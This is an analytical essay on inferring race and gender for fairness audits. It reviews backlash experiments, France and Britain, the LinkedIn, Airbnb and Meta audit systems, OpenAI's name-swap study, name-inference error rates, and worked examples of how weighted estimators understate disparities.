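The best-known experiments are in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies*, by the psychologists Hetey and Eberhardt (2014). In one, a researcher showed 62 white Californian voters photographs of prison inmates. Some saw a set in which 25% of the inmates were Black, and others saw a set in which 45% were. She then offered them a real petition to soften the state's "three strikes" law, which imposed long sentences on repeat offenders. About 52% of those who had seen fewer Black inmates signed, compared with 27% of the others. The second experiment gave white New Yorkers statistics instead of photographs. About 33% of those told that 40% of prisoners were Black were willing to sign a petition against the police tactic of stopping and searching pedestrians, compared with 12% of those told that 60% were. The second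 group was also more worried about crime, which seemed to explain their reluctance.

These results should worry anyone who expects a published disparity to build support for reform. They are weaker evidence on whether to count people by race at all. The samples were small, and everyone in both experiments saw a racial mix, so the experiments compared a larger Black share with a smaller one and did not test the effect of showing no racial figures. Prison statistics can also lead readers to think about crimes by Black people, whereas a fairness audit reports an institution's mistakes.

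*Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions among White U.S. residents* (Skinner-Dorkenoo et al., 2022) reports a survey and an experiment. In the survey of 498 white Americans, those who thought the racial disparities in Covid-19 were larger feared the disease less, and those who feared it less supported fewer precautions. In the experiment, with 1,505 other white Americans, reading about the disparities and the lasting inequalities behind them reduced participants' fear of the disease, their support for precautions and their empathy for people at risk.

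In a later essay, Hetey and Eberhardt made a common recommendation, that people who publish disparities add the history and the institutional causes so that readers do not fall back on stereotypes. Readers in this study got that kind of context, and it did not prevent the effect. Self-interest may account for part of the effect, since white readers learned that they were in less danger than they had thought. That would explain their lower fear but not their lower empathy.

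Other experiments suggest that the reaction depends on the audience. Harell and Lieberman (2021) also told Americans about racial disparities in Covid-19 deaths. White participants with warm feelings towards Black people then wanted a stronger public health response, while those with colder feelings wanted a weaker one. In a well-known 2007 study, Peffley and Hurwitz reported that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty after hearing that it was unfair to Black people. But when Butler, Nyhan and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting white backlash* (2018), they found no such backlash.

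Together, these studies make it likely that publishing a disparity sometimes backfires among white Americans, especially those who already feel cold towards the group concerned. This gives auditors a reason to think about who reads their results, but not a good reason to stop measuring, because a regulator or an engineering team can act on a gap without publicizing it. None of these experiments showed readers an audit that blamed an institution and proposed a repair.

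### France and Britain

Comparing France with Britain gives a rough test of what happens when a country doesn't collect figures on race. Britain has asked about ethnic group in its census since 1991, and its public bodies publish many results by ethnicity. France records people's birthplace and nationality, but not their race.

In May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK's Office for National Statistics linked death records to census answers and reported that Black people in England and Wales were more than four times as likely to die of the disease as white people of the same age. That July the French statistics office, Insee, compared deaths in March and April 2020 with the same months of 2019, by country of birth rather than ethnicity. Deaths had risen by 22% among people born in France, 48% among those born abroad, and 114% among those born in Africa outside the Maghreb. Country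 of birth was enough to reveal a serious disparity, which weakens the claim that France cannot find such gaps without ethnic data. But Insee counted Black people born in France to African immigrants with everyone else born there, so its figures could not show whether they faced the same danger as their parents.

British police record the ethnicity of people they stop and search. The French state refused to classify people this way, and the lack of official data on police stops pushed researchers towards a method that many critics of inference dislike even more. Researchers for the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, stood in and around Paris railway stations and judged by eye who was white, Black or Arab. Their report, *Profiling Minorities* (2009), covered more than 500 stops and found that the police were about six times as likely to stop Black people as white people,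 and more than seven times as likely to stop people who looked Arab.

France keeps no official statistics on race and Britain does, but the best comparison found more hiring discrimination in France. *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (Quillian, Heath and colleagues, 2019) combined 97 experiments in nine countries in which researchers sent employers applications that differed in the applicant's apparent ethnicity. France had the highest rate of discrimination, well above Britain's. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that counting people by race hardens the groups, and with the hope that race fades once the state stops recording it. It does not show that ethnic statistics reduce discrimination, because the two countries also differ in their colonial history, labour markets and immigrant populations. Sweden and Germany also keep no official statistics on race, and Sweden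 had the second-highest rate while Germany had one of the lowest.

### What would settle the question

No experiment can settle whether a state should recognize people only as citizens, not as members of groups, because that is a disagreement about what equality requires. But better studies could settle much of the dispute over whether counting people by group makes the divisions between groups more rigid.

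A study could give readers from every group different versions of the same audit. Some would see overall error rates with no breakdown by group, some the gap between groups alone, and some the gap with its cause and the planned repair. Weeks later, the researchers would measure what the readers thought of each group and whether they supported the repair. If seeing a breakdown made people more hostile, even when the audit explained the gap, auditors would have a strong reason to report only to those who can fix the problem.

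Another study would follow employers that begin to collect ethnic data at different times. Researchers would send them matched job applications before and after the change, and ask their staff how strongly they identify with their ethnic group. Supporters of anti-classification should expect discrimination or division to grow after data collection starts, and defenders of audits should expect discrimination to fall.

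Concern about division could reverse the usual preference for asking people their race over inferring it. If having to choose a race on a form led staff to see themselves and each other in more racial terms, asking would cause the harm, whereas an estimate that nobody hears about would not. An opponent of classification who cared only about division would then have to prefer inferring, even though it gives people no say.

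## The case for measuring groups without labelling anyone

Most of the objections so far concern deciding that a particular person is Black, female or disabled. A fairness audit can skip that step. It needs group averages, such as the share of Black applicants whom a lender wrongly rejects, and an auditor can estimate these without deciding who belongs to each group. Some tests for bias need no information about users' groups at all. Supporters of this compromise think it can reveal discrimination without classifying any individual.

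### Counting people in fractions

The main tool is the weighted estimator, which was also used in a study of US tax audits. It multiplies each person's outcome by their probability of belonging to the group, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the probabilities.

Suppose a lender has three applicants. BISG, the method that works from surname and address, gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 of being Black. The lender wrongly rejects only the applicant at 0.9. If a wrongful rejection counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the estimated rates are:

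Black applicants: (0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0) ÷ (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 60%

Other applicants: (0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0) ÷ (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.1 ÷ 1.5 = about 7%

Every applicant counts partly towards both averages, and the lender never decides whether the rejected applicant is Black. If it had assigned everyone to their more likely group, the applicant with a 0.4 probability of being Black would have counted only as "other". A real audit needs thousands of people, and its result can still mislead, as it did for the imaginary chatbot that talked down to women who asked technical questions.

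Using probabilities instead of labels does not by itself protect anyone's privacy. A probability of 0.9 next to a person's name is close to a label, so a company that wants to avoid labelling people also has to control who can see the probabilities and for how long.

### LinkedIn's encrypted audit

LinkedIn has gone furthest in avoiding labels on individuals. About 6% of its US members have stated their race in its survey, and BISG supplies probabilities for the rest. Osoba and colleagues considered storing a table of race data with deliberate errors, so that nobody could rely on any single entry. They rejected the idea because it would have attached lasting, and possibly wrong, labels to members. The system they built keeps the estimates only while a test is running.

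Two teams carry out each test. The testing team handles the race estimates. The product team runs the AI system under test, so it knows how the system scored each member and what happened afterwards. They proceed as follows:

1. The testing team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that anyone who later saw a record could not be sure it was the member's real answer. It combines the answers with the BISG probabilities and slightly lowers every probability above 0.825, because a value close to 1 could give away who had answered the survey.
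2. The testing team encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
3. The product team encrypts the IDs again with its own key, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends a table of its own, with encrypted IDs and encrypted outcomes.
4. The testing team adds its encryption to the IDs in the product team's table. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so a member's ID now looks the same in both tables. The team matches the rows without learning whose they are, then deletes the IDs.
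5. The testing team decrypts the probabilities but cannot read the outcomes. Their encryption allows it to add them up, or multiply them by a known number, without decrypting them. The weighted estimator needs nothing else until the final division.
6. The testing team multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same random number and sends both to the product team, which decrypts them and divides. The random number cancels out, so the product team learns the average but not the totals behind it.

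Neither team ever holds a member's identity, race estimate and outcome together. At the start, however, the testing team holds identities and race estimates together in readable form, so members rely on it to delete its copy as promised.

Because of this protection, testing and debugging the exchange between the teams took at least ten times as much work as for a comparable program run by one team. To check that the encryption did not distort the results, the engineers invented 40,000 searches with known gaps between neighbouring candidates, and the system recovered the gaps to within 0.0003. The test did not measure how well BISG estimates the race of real members, because the race probabilities in the invented data were random.

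### What LinkedIn measured

Osoba and colleagues report two measurements of working systems. In one, they applied the comparison of neighbouring candidates, described earlier, to a system that ranks members. The method weights each pair by the probability that the upper member belongs to one group multiplied by the probability that the lower member belongs to another. If these are 0.3 and 0.8, the pair counts as 0.24 of a pair from those two groups. This assumes that the two people's group memberships are independent, but a ranking may put similar people next to each other.

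Testing six racial categories would have required many examples of each of 15 combinations of groups, so the engineers merged the categories into two. One contained Black, Hispanic and Native American members, whom LinkedIn calls historically marginalised, and the other contained everyone else. The engineers found no sign that the system placed either group too high or too low in the top six positions. But merging the categories could hide a disadvantage for Black members if Hispanic members had an advantage. The test also could not show whether the system treated Asian members worse than white ones.

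The other measurement covered a job recommendation system and kept all six categories. The engineers scored each list by how close the useful items were to the top, with 1 for a perfect order. They calculated a range for each group's average to allow for chance, and because all the ranges overlapped, they classed the system as having low bias.

Yet every group scored below 80% of the figure for the whole test dataset, which could not happen if both figures described the same people. Each person's probabilities add up to one, so the average of the six group scores, weighted by size, must equal the overall score, and at least one group must match or exceed it. The overall figure must therefore include people whom the race test left out. Osoba and colleagues reach the same conclusion and think the most likely cause is geography. They excluded members outside the United States, where BISG does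 not work, and residents of some states because of local privacy laws.

If they are right, members in the race test got noticeably worse recommendations than members outside it, which nobody has explained. LinkedIn designed this metric to flag a group that falls too far below the overall figure. Because that figure described a different population, the engineers relied mainly on whether the ranges overlapped. That standard is lenient because two ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The ranges also leave out the uncertainty in BISG, and imprecise estimates of race tend to shrink the measured gap. The result makes a large gap between the groups in the test less likely, but it is weak evidence of no gap.

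### Airbnb and Meta

Project Lighthouse, Airbnb's study of hosts, labels people and then hides the labels. An outside partner records each guest's perceived race, and Airbnb protects the records with two techniques that Andrus and Villeneuve explain. It makes details such as dates or places less precise until several people share every combination of them, and it alters the sensitive entries so that someone who knew everything else about a guest still could not be sure of their race. Compared with LinkedIn's system, this gives better evidence about hosts' prejudice but gives guests more to object to, because a stranger has looked at their photograph and chosen a race. Osoba and colleagues describe the project in the present tense, but they cite Airbnb's 2020 announcement, which is weak evidence that it is still running.

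Meta goes beyond measurement and uses its estimates to change who sees an ad. In June 2022 the US government alleged that Facebook's housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other traits. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta settled by paying $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreeing to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Meta launched the system for housing ads in January 2023 and planned to add job and credit ads, according to its *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). By mid-2025 the system covered all three.

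Meta uses the gender that users state and estimates their race with BISG. For each ad, it takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and calculates each group's share of all the ads shown to them over the past 30 days. It then compares this with the group's share of the showings of that particular ad. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which men and women should each get half the showings, but men get 40% and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men.

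Ads on Meta's platforms compete in automatic auctions, and the system reduces the variance by raising or lowering an ad's bid for a particular viewer. The software that adjusts the bid receives the latest variance figures and a list of numbers that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's race or gender. The list may contain much of that information anyway, as the representations in medical-imaging models do. Meta can therefore avoid assigning anyone a race while a person's probable race still affects whether a job ad reaches them.

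Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced the variance, but the ads that used it reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. When the researchers instead split an ad's budget, the ad reached more people in every group than under Meta's system, at a lower cost.

One problem is that the settlement counts showings, not people. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero. Meta could also meet its targets by showing an ad less to the group that sees it most, without showing it to anyone new. Every ad with enough showings counts equally, so Meta could correct many small ads and leave the largest ones unchanged. The targets also require only 81% of housing ads with at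 least 1,000 showings to have a variance by estimated race of 10% or less.

Protecting users' privacy also makes Meta's system harder to check. The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, which Meta pays with the Justice Department's consent, receives only totals for each ad, to which Meta has added random noise. Guidehouse can check Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking the totals themselves. LinkedIn's design has a similar drawback, because nobody can inspect the estimates once the teams delete them.

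When the parties agreed on the targets in 2023, the Justice Department said court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta has not had to submit the system to outside review since that date.

### Swapping the name

Auditors can test a chatbot for bias without estimating anyone's group by changing the information it is given about a user and checking whether its answer changes. Economists have long tested employers this way. In an experiment published in 2004, job applications with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

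*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied this idea to ChatGPT, which at the time had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers collected about 1.1 million opening messages from paying users and sorted most of them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. Six models then answered messages as if the user had a name typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The researchers classified the names they had chosen, but did not need to know anything about the people who wrote the messages.

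GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own models, compared the answers. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women tended to get early childhood projects and men engineering projects, that would be a harmful stereotype. When the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to whom, it found a stereotype in almost any difference, and often still found one after they swapped which answer was said to have gone to whom. They therefore hid the names and asked it whether there was a stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to which group.

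Chance alone can also produce pairs of answers that look like stereotypes. Suppose ChatGPT picks education or engineering at random for every user. In a quarter of pairs the woman gets education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse happens. The researchers subtracted the second figure from the first, which gives zero here because the name made no difference.

In every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, the resulting rate for gender was below 0.1% of pairs for random chats and below 1% for every task. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories. Rates were roughly three to twelve times as high before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards the answers developers prefer. The quality of the answers did not differ detectably by gender or race. A rate of 0.1% is small for any one user, but in a million chats it would mean about a thousand answers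 that were more stereotyped because of a name.

The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender. The team asked people to rate a sample of the same answers and compared their average ratings with GPT-4o's. For gender stereotypes the correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.67 for stereotypes about Black people and only 0.34 for those about Hispanic people.

As a result of the study, OpenAI added internal evaluations to track these biases. Eloundou and colleagues also published the instructions needed to repeat the test with other names or profiles. Yan, Wu and Le's 2026 film experiment, described earlier, has a similar design but changes a hint, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, instead of a name.

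Changing only the name leaves out much of what might cause a chatbot to treat people differently. Members of different groups write differently and ask about different things, but this test holds the message constant. For example, it could not detect a chatbot giving worse answers to people with limited English, which other researchers have reported. The study also covered only two genders, four races and messages in English, and did not cover disability or age.

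Swapping names also cannot detect discrimination that does not depend on names or other signs of race. The US tax agency ignored race, so changing the name on a tax return would almost certainly have made no difference, yet the estimated averages for each group showed a large gap. Passing a name-swapping test shows that a company's system does not react to names, but not that it treats groups equally.

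### Doing without groups altogether

Some methods avoid using groups by calculating the worst result that any group above a certain size could have. Suppose a system makes errors for 8 of its 1,000 users. Even if all eight belonged to the same group of 100, that group's error rate would be 8%. The company can promise every group of at least 100 people, including groups nobody has thought to name, that its error rate is no higher than this. But if the system makes 80 errors, the limit rises to 80%, which is too high to be useful. The calculation also doesn't show whether the errors fall on one group or are spread evenly, which an audit for discrimination has to find out.

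An auditor can also check whether a system treats similar people alike, for example by looking for pairs of borrowers with the same income and debts who received different decisions. Someone still has to decide what makes two people similar, and that choice can hide unfair treatment. The British admissions algorithm that marked applicants down for attending a weaker school treated everyone from the same school alike. An auditor who accepted school quality as a fair basis for comparison would have found nothing wrong.

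Andrus and Villeneuve also recommend small surveys and interviews. They cite a suggestion by Tomasev and colleagues that companies ask queer people how they experience a service, and look for places where its design assumes that everyone is straight, instead of trying to label queer people more accurately. Like a check for barriers that stop keyboard users from finishing a form, this can show what to fix. But a few interviews cannot establish how often a problem occurs, and a regulator would find it hard to base a penalty on them.

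These methods suit traits that are dangerous to record or hard to infer, and they work best when one feature causes the problem and the company can change it. They are poor substitutes for estimates of race in lending or tax audits, where each decision may look reasonable and a problem appears only in the average.

### What encryption leaves untouched

Encryption can stop people from tracing data back to an individual. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that this protects people from having their race exposed and from some misuse. But they argue that privacy also means having some influence over what data about you exists and how others use it, which encryption does not provide. Encryption also does not prevent misrepresentation.

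Both complaints apply to LinkedIn. Members who leave the survey blank still get an estimate unless they live in an excluded state, though the estimate exists only during the calculation. The six categories come from a 1997 federal standard that has no category for people of Middle Eastern descent. The government added one in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Until LinkedIn changes its categories, an Iranian American member probably counts mostly towards the average for white members. If the job recommendations served Middle Eastern members badly, the test would not show it, however well LinkedIn encrypted the data. LinkedIn also decided to merge Black, Hispanic and Native American members for one test.

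A defender could reply that nobody sees the estimate for an individual member, so the audit does not misrepresent that person to anyone. This is a good answer to a worry about reputation, but it does not help members whose group is missing from the results or satisfy those who wanted to be asked.

### Governance by the people described

Andrus and Villeneuve want the people described by the data to govern it. They discuss data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and decide together how others may use it, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee holds the data and negotiates with companies on the members' behalf. Either could also use encryption. Members would have a say in which categories an audit uses, which tests it runs and what counts as fair.

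Their real example comes from Indigenous peoples. Governments outside the tribes have often measured who is Native by "blood quantum", the fraction of a person's ancestry that officials count as Native. Tribes that have run their own data collection have rejected such standards and used their own definitions of membership. This changed who the figures described, which encryption could not have done.

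Companies would have difficulty copying this example because tribes have governments that can speak for their members, and those governments had authority over membership before anyone collected data. Black LinkedIn users and people who see housing ads on Facebook have no comparable body. Someone would have to decide who represents them, and representatives can define a group in a way that excludes people who consider themselves part of it. Defining membership is also a different task from auditing an algorithm, and Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge that a cooperative would need some expertise in fairness testing.

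They see other difficulties too. A trust that paid for data would attract poorer people in particular, who would then have less privacy than everyone else. Members' data can also reveal things about people who never joined. Companies have little reason to deal with a cooperative unless the law or public pressure pushes them to. And a cooperative that relies on volunteers would probably have the same problem as LinkedIn's survey, since too few people may join to support an audit.

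A more modest version would avoid that last problem. A panel drawn from the affected groups could oversee an audit that uses estimates, without collecting anyone's data itself. It could choose the categories, refuse tests it considered harmful and insist that the company publish the results. LinkedIn consulted its own staff and outside experts when designing its system, but a panel would have the power to refuse. That power might have mattered in the Meta settlement, where people looking for a home would have had good reason to insist that Meta count how many people an ad reached instead of how often it appeared.

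The need is probably greater outside the United States. Osoba and colleagues note that American auditors can borrow a standard set of racial categories that most people recognise, whereas in the European Union the relevant distinctions vary by country and may concern migration, religion or Roma descent. A company that wants to measure discrimination there must define the groups before it can estimate anything, and it has no census category to use if the people concerned disagree with its definitions.

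## Does the wrong lie in the mistakes or in the guess?

If a company had a tool that inferred everyone's race, gender and disability without error, some objections to demographic inference would disappear. The tool would misgender nobody, and the audit's averages would be right. Other objections would remain or get stronger. For example, the company would know whether an employee was disabled even if the employee had left that question blank.

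Critics often object both to the mistakes and to the guess itself, but the remedies differ. If the mistakes are the problem, critics should want companies to build more accurate tools. Greater accuracy would not fix a wrong that lies in guessing, and may make the intrusion worse. In their critique of name-based inference, Gautam and colleagues ask whether a name can show a person's group, and separately whether anyone should use it that way. Three of them are trans and have names that the popular tools probably cannot interpret.

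### Three guesses

A Black woman applies for a car loan, and the lender does not ask her race. Its software estimates a 0.95 probability that she is Black, averages that figure with thousands of others and deletes it before anyone sees it. If only mistakes are wrong, she has nothing to complain about. An advocate of self-identification would still say that the lender should have asked her, and would object just as strongly if the estimate had been 0.05. That complaint seems weak if the lender announces the check and lets borrowers opt out.

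Suppose an employer estimates its staff's sexual orientation for an audit, and the spreadsheet reaches a manager who dislikes gay people. One man on it is gay and has told nobody at work. Because the estimate is correct, it outs him. Straight colleagues whom the software marks as gay could suffer too, but a more accurate tool would spare more of them and expose more men like him. Much of the wrong lies in the disclosure, since a leak could also have outed him if he had stated his orientation on a form. But he could have left the form blank, and the guess took away that option.

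A wrong guess can do harm even if it only enters an average. Suppose a journal wants to know whether it rejects women's papers more often, and it infers its authors' gender from their names. The software labels a Chinese economist as a man, though she is a woman. No editor sees the label, and nobody treats her differently because of it. But if the journal rejected her paper because she is a woman, the audit counts her as a rejected man, and her rejection becomes evidence that the journal is fair to women. She and the other women who submit papers are worse off as a result, whether or not she would mind the label. Better tools could in principle prevent this.

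### Whose names the tools misread

How much of the wrong better tools could remove depends on whom current tools misclassify, and why. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), surveyed 19,924 scholars who had published in sociology, economics or communication journals, and compared what they said about themselves with what popular software inferred from their names. Only 14% of the scholars contacted took part, so the overall error rates may not hold elsewhere, but the rates for particular groups are probably more reliable.

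The leading gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6% of the people in the study. It was wrong 3.5 times as often about women as about men. It misclassified 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men, and it was wrong about every non-binary person because it can only return "male" or "female". Even among people who are not transgender, it misgendered disabled people 60% more often than others, for reasons the study could not establish.

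The pattern for race was almost the reverse. The best of four race tools mislabelled fewer than 10% of Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese and white scholars, but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern and North African scholars. Overall accuracy ranged from 47% to 86%, although the team counted a guess as correct if any label from the tool matched any label the person had chosen. These tools used only names. BISG also uses an address, so it would probably do better in the United States.

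Better software cannot prevent many of these mistakes. Two Chinese names, one for men and one for women, can have different characters and tones but both become "Wei" in an English-language database. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, a tool that labels every Leslie a woman will be wrong about 23% of them, however much data it learns from. Black and white Americans share many names because of slavery, which makes it harder to infer race from a name.

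In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) tested three gender-inference tools on 11,999 marathon runners of 137 nationalities. The best tool, NamSor, misclassified 4.8% of runners overall, with error rates of 0.4% for Europeans and 23% for Chinese runners. When only labels with at least 90% confidence were accepted, NamSor misclassified about 1% of the names it labelled but left about a fifth of the runners without a label. Many of those were probably Chinese, so an audit with this threshold would avoid misgendering Chinese women mainly by leaving them out.

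Misgendering can do serious damage, and Lockhart and colleagues cite research that links it to poorer health and to violence. That research mostly concerns people whom others misgender in daily life, so it is weak evidence about a label that exists only inside an audit. They think unseen labels can still do harm, because these continue a long history of scientists and officials sorting people, and may strengthen the belief that gender is binary and visible at a glance. They propose five principles, and say that the right one depends on the data and the question:

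1. Refuse when the inference has no good justification. Researchers already decline to infer sexuality, disability or class from names, even when the information would be useful.
2. Use names to study how others perceive people, for example whether reviewers reject authors with East Asian names, but not how people identify.
3. Fit the tool to the population in question, with the help of experts who know it.
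4. Apply the tool only to groups for which it is accurate.
5. Report only figures for whole groups, after checking them against a survey of the same population.

The study of US tax audits would break the principle about perception but nearly meets the one about group figures, because the researchers published averages and checked their estimates against voters' own answers. Advocates of self-identification can therefore use the survey to show that a low overall error rate may hide a very high one for a small group. The survey also supports people who would estimate gaps without labelling anyone.

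### What a chat history adds

Names contain limited information, so an auditor who wants fewer mistakes needs more personal material. The ChatGPT histories that 1,057 paid volunteers in four countries donated to Zaman and Garimella show what such material can reveal. The language model Llama 3.3 removed the messages in which people described themselves, then guessed their country, gender and age from the rest. It therefore made its guesses from messages it had already classed as safe.

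Its overall scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age hide large differences between groups:

| Group | People | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Living in India | 456 | 95% |
| Living in Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Living in Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Living in Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
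| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |

Llama classified 165 of 360 women as men, which Zaman and Garimella describe as half. In 113 of the 124 cases where it placed someone outside the four countries, it chose the United States or Britain.

People have opposite reasons to object to this. The model treats technical questions as a sign that the user is male, which identifies most men correctly. A young man who asks about code loses his privacy, because the model infers his gender even though the filter deleted what he had said about himself. It misidentifies a woman who asks about code as a man.

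The study therefore supports the charges of both exposure and misrecognition, and it suggests that accuracy cannot answer both. A model that recognised the technical women would stop misgendering them, but it would also infer something they had not disclosed. The results give little support to defenders of inference, since a company that used this method to check whether ChatGPT gives women worse answers would count almost half the women as men. Newer models would probably guess better, or refuse to guess. The participants were younger and more fluent in English than most people in their countries, which may have made some guesses easier.

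Zaman and Garimella asked 212 of the Indian participants about caste but did not have the model guess it, because that could lend legitimacy to caste profiling by software. Their reason would hold even if every guess were right, so it places the wrong in the guess. But they had the model guess the same people's religion and how they voted in 2024, and it scored 0.83 for religion from YouTube searches alone. Anyone who thinks inferring caste is wrong in itself needs to explain why inferring religion is different.

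### How correct probabilities hide a gap

An audit that averages probabilities without labeling anyone can still go wrong, even when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that three-quarters of the people assigned a probability of 0.75 belong to the group.

Suppose 2,000 people apply to a lender, and half of them belong to group A. The auditor's tool gives 1,000 applicants a probability of 0.75 of belonging to A, and the other 1,000 a probability of 0.25. The lender refuses 30% of A's members and 10% of everyone else:

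| Probability of A | A's members refused | Others refused | All refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 225 of 750 | 25 of 250 | 250 of 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 75 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 150 of 1,000 |

The true gap is 20 percentage points. But the auditor sees only the first and last columns, and the weighted estimator gives:

Group A: (0.75 × 250 + 0.25 × 150) ÷ 1,000 = 22.5%

Others: (0.25 × 250 + 0.75 × 150) ÷ 1,000 = 17.5%

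The audit reports a gap of 5 points. The probabilities are accurate for the applicants as a whole but not for those the lender refused. Among people with a 0.75 probability of belonging to A, A's members make up three-quarters of the applicants but 90% of the refusals (225 of 250). The estimator assigns only three-quarters of those refusals to A. Among people with a probability of 0.25, A's members make up half the refusals, but the estimator assigns only a quarter of them to A.

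McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, explain the general rule. For two groups, the estimator puts A's refusal rate too low by:

[the average of p × (1 − p) × d] ÷ [A's share of all applicants]

Here p is an applicant's probability of belonging to A, and d is how much more often the lender refuses A's members than other people with the same name and address. In the example, the estimated refusal rate for A is too low by (0.75 × 0.25 × 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 points, and the rate for everyone else is too high by the same amount.

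The term p × (1 − p) reaches zero only when p is 0 or 1. If the tool gave probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the estimator would find about 16 of the 20 points. Better tools therefore improve the audit, but they do so by identifying each person's group with more certainty, which is what worries people who object to the guess.

Auditing more people does not correct an underestimated gap. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) used simulations to show that uncertainty about individuals' race generally adds little random error to the estimate. A lender with millions of customers would get a very precise figure that was still too small.

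The shortfall can be large. McCartan and colleagues estimated how much more often Black voters in North Carolina register as Democrats than white voters do. The weighted estimator gave a gap of 24.1 points, but the voters' own records showed 54.6. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of small-business loans on the online marketplace Lendio, in which the estimator gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 points with probabilities based on images.

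If Black taxpayers are audited more often than other people with similar names and addresses, the weighted estimate understates the racial gap in tax audits. This helps defenders of inference, because critics cannot then dismiss the gap as a product of bad guesses. But it also means that a company can find little bias when there is more. LinkedIn used this estimator when it classed its job recommendations as having low bias.

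An auditor who assigns everyone their most likely race can understate or overstate a racial gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched the stated race of North Carolina voters with car insurance prices in their ZIP codes. If a fifth of the people a tool labels Black are white, their prices are included in the average for "Black" customers, which shrinks the measured gap. But the tool is also more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas. If insurers charge more there, the people labeled Black may pay more than Black customers in general, which makes the gap look too big. Two earlier studies of mortgages found that labels from BISG overstated the gap.

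### Limits on the true gap

An auditor can instead report the range of gaps that fits the data. Xin and colleagues describe a method by Kallus and colleagues that finds this range without assuming anything about how the lender treats each group. In the example, the lender refused 400 people. They could all belong to A, which would make the refusal rates 40% for A and zero for everyone else, or they could all be outside A, which would reverse those rates. The range therefore runs from 40 points against A to 40 points in A's favour, which is too wide to be useful to a regulator.

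The two assumptions that the tax researchers checked against voter records narrow the range of possible gaps. Here the first would mean that the lender refuses A's members at least as often as others with the same probability of being in A. The second would mean that, within each group, it refuses people with the higher probability at least as often as the rest. If both hold, the true gap lies between the weighted estimate of 5 points and the regression estimate of 20 points. The regression estimate is 10 ÷ 0.5, because refusals rise by 10 points when the probability rises by 0.5.

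McCartan and colleagues replace these assumptions with a single one, that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded respects. If people with one surname are then refused more often than people with another in the same area, it must be because more of them belong to the group that the lender refuses more often. Their method raised the estimated gap among voters from 24.1 points to 48.5. It would be a bad choice for an audit of recruiters, who read applicants' names and may react to them. It can also fail when a category is too broad. For example, an Asian American called Gupta is likely to have a higher income than Asian Americans in general, so surname is related to income even among people recorded as the same race.

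Outside auditors of advertising have less data, because platforms tell them only how many people in each audience saw an ad. Imana and colleagues correct for the tool's known error rates. Suppose 80% of the people on an auditor's "Black" list are Black, 80% of those on the "white" list are white, and everyone else on each list belongs to the other group. An ad that reaches 30% of Black people and 10% of white people reaches 26% of the first list and 14% of the second. The auditor sees a gap of 12 points, and can recover the true gap of 20 points by dividing 12 by 0.6, the difference between the two lists' shares of Black people. This works if the platform treats people on the wrong list like other members of their real group. In simulations, auditors who ignored the errors missed real bias when it was small or when the ad had reached few people.

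All these methods strengthen the case for measuring groups without labelling anyone, because they improve the estimate without revealing more about any individual. They still require some people to state their race, because otherwise nobody can check the assumptions or the error rates.

### Correcting a system with guessed labels

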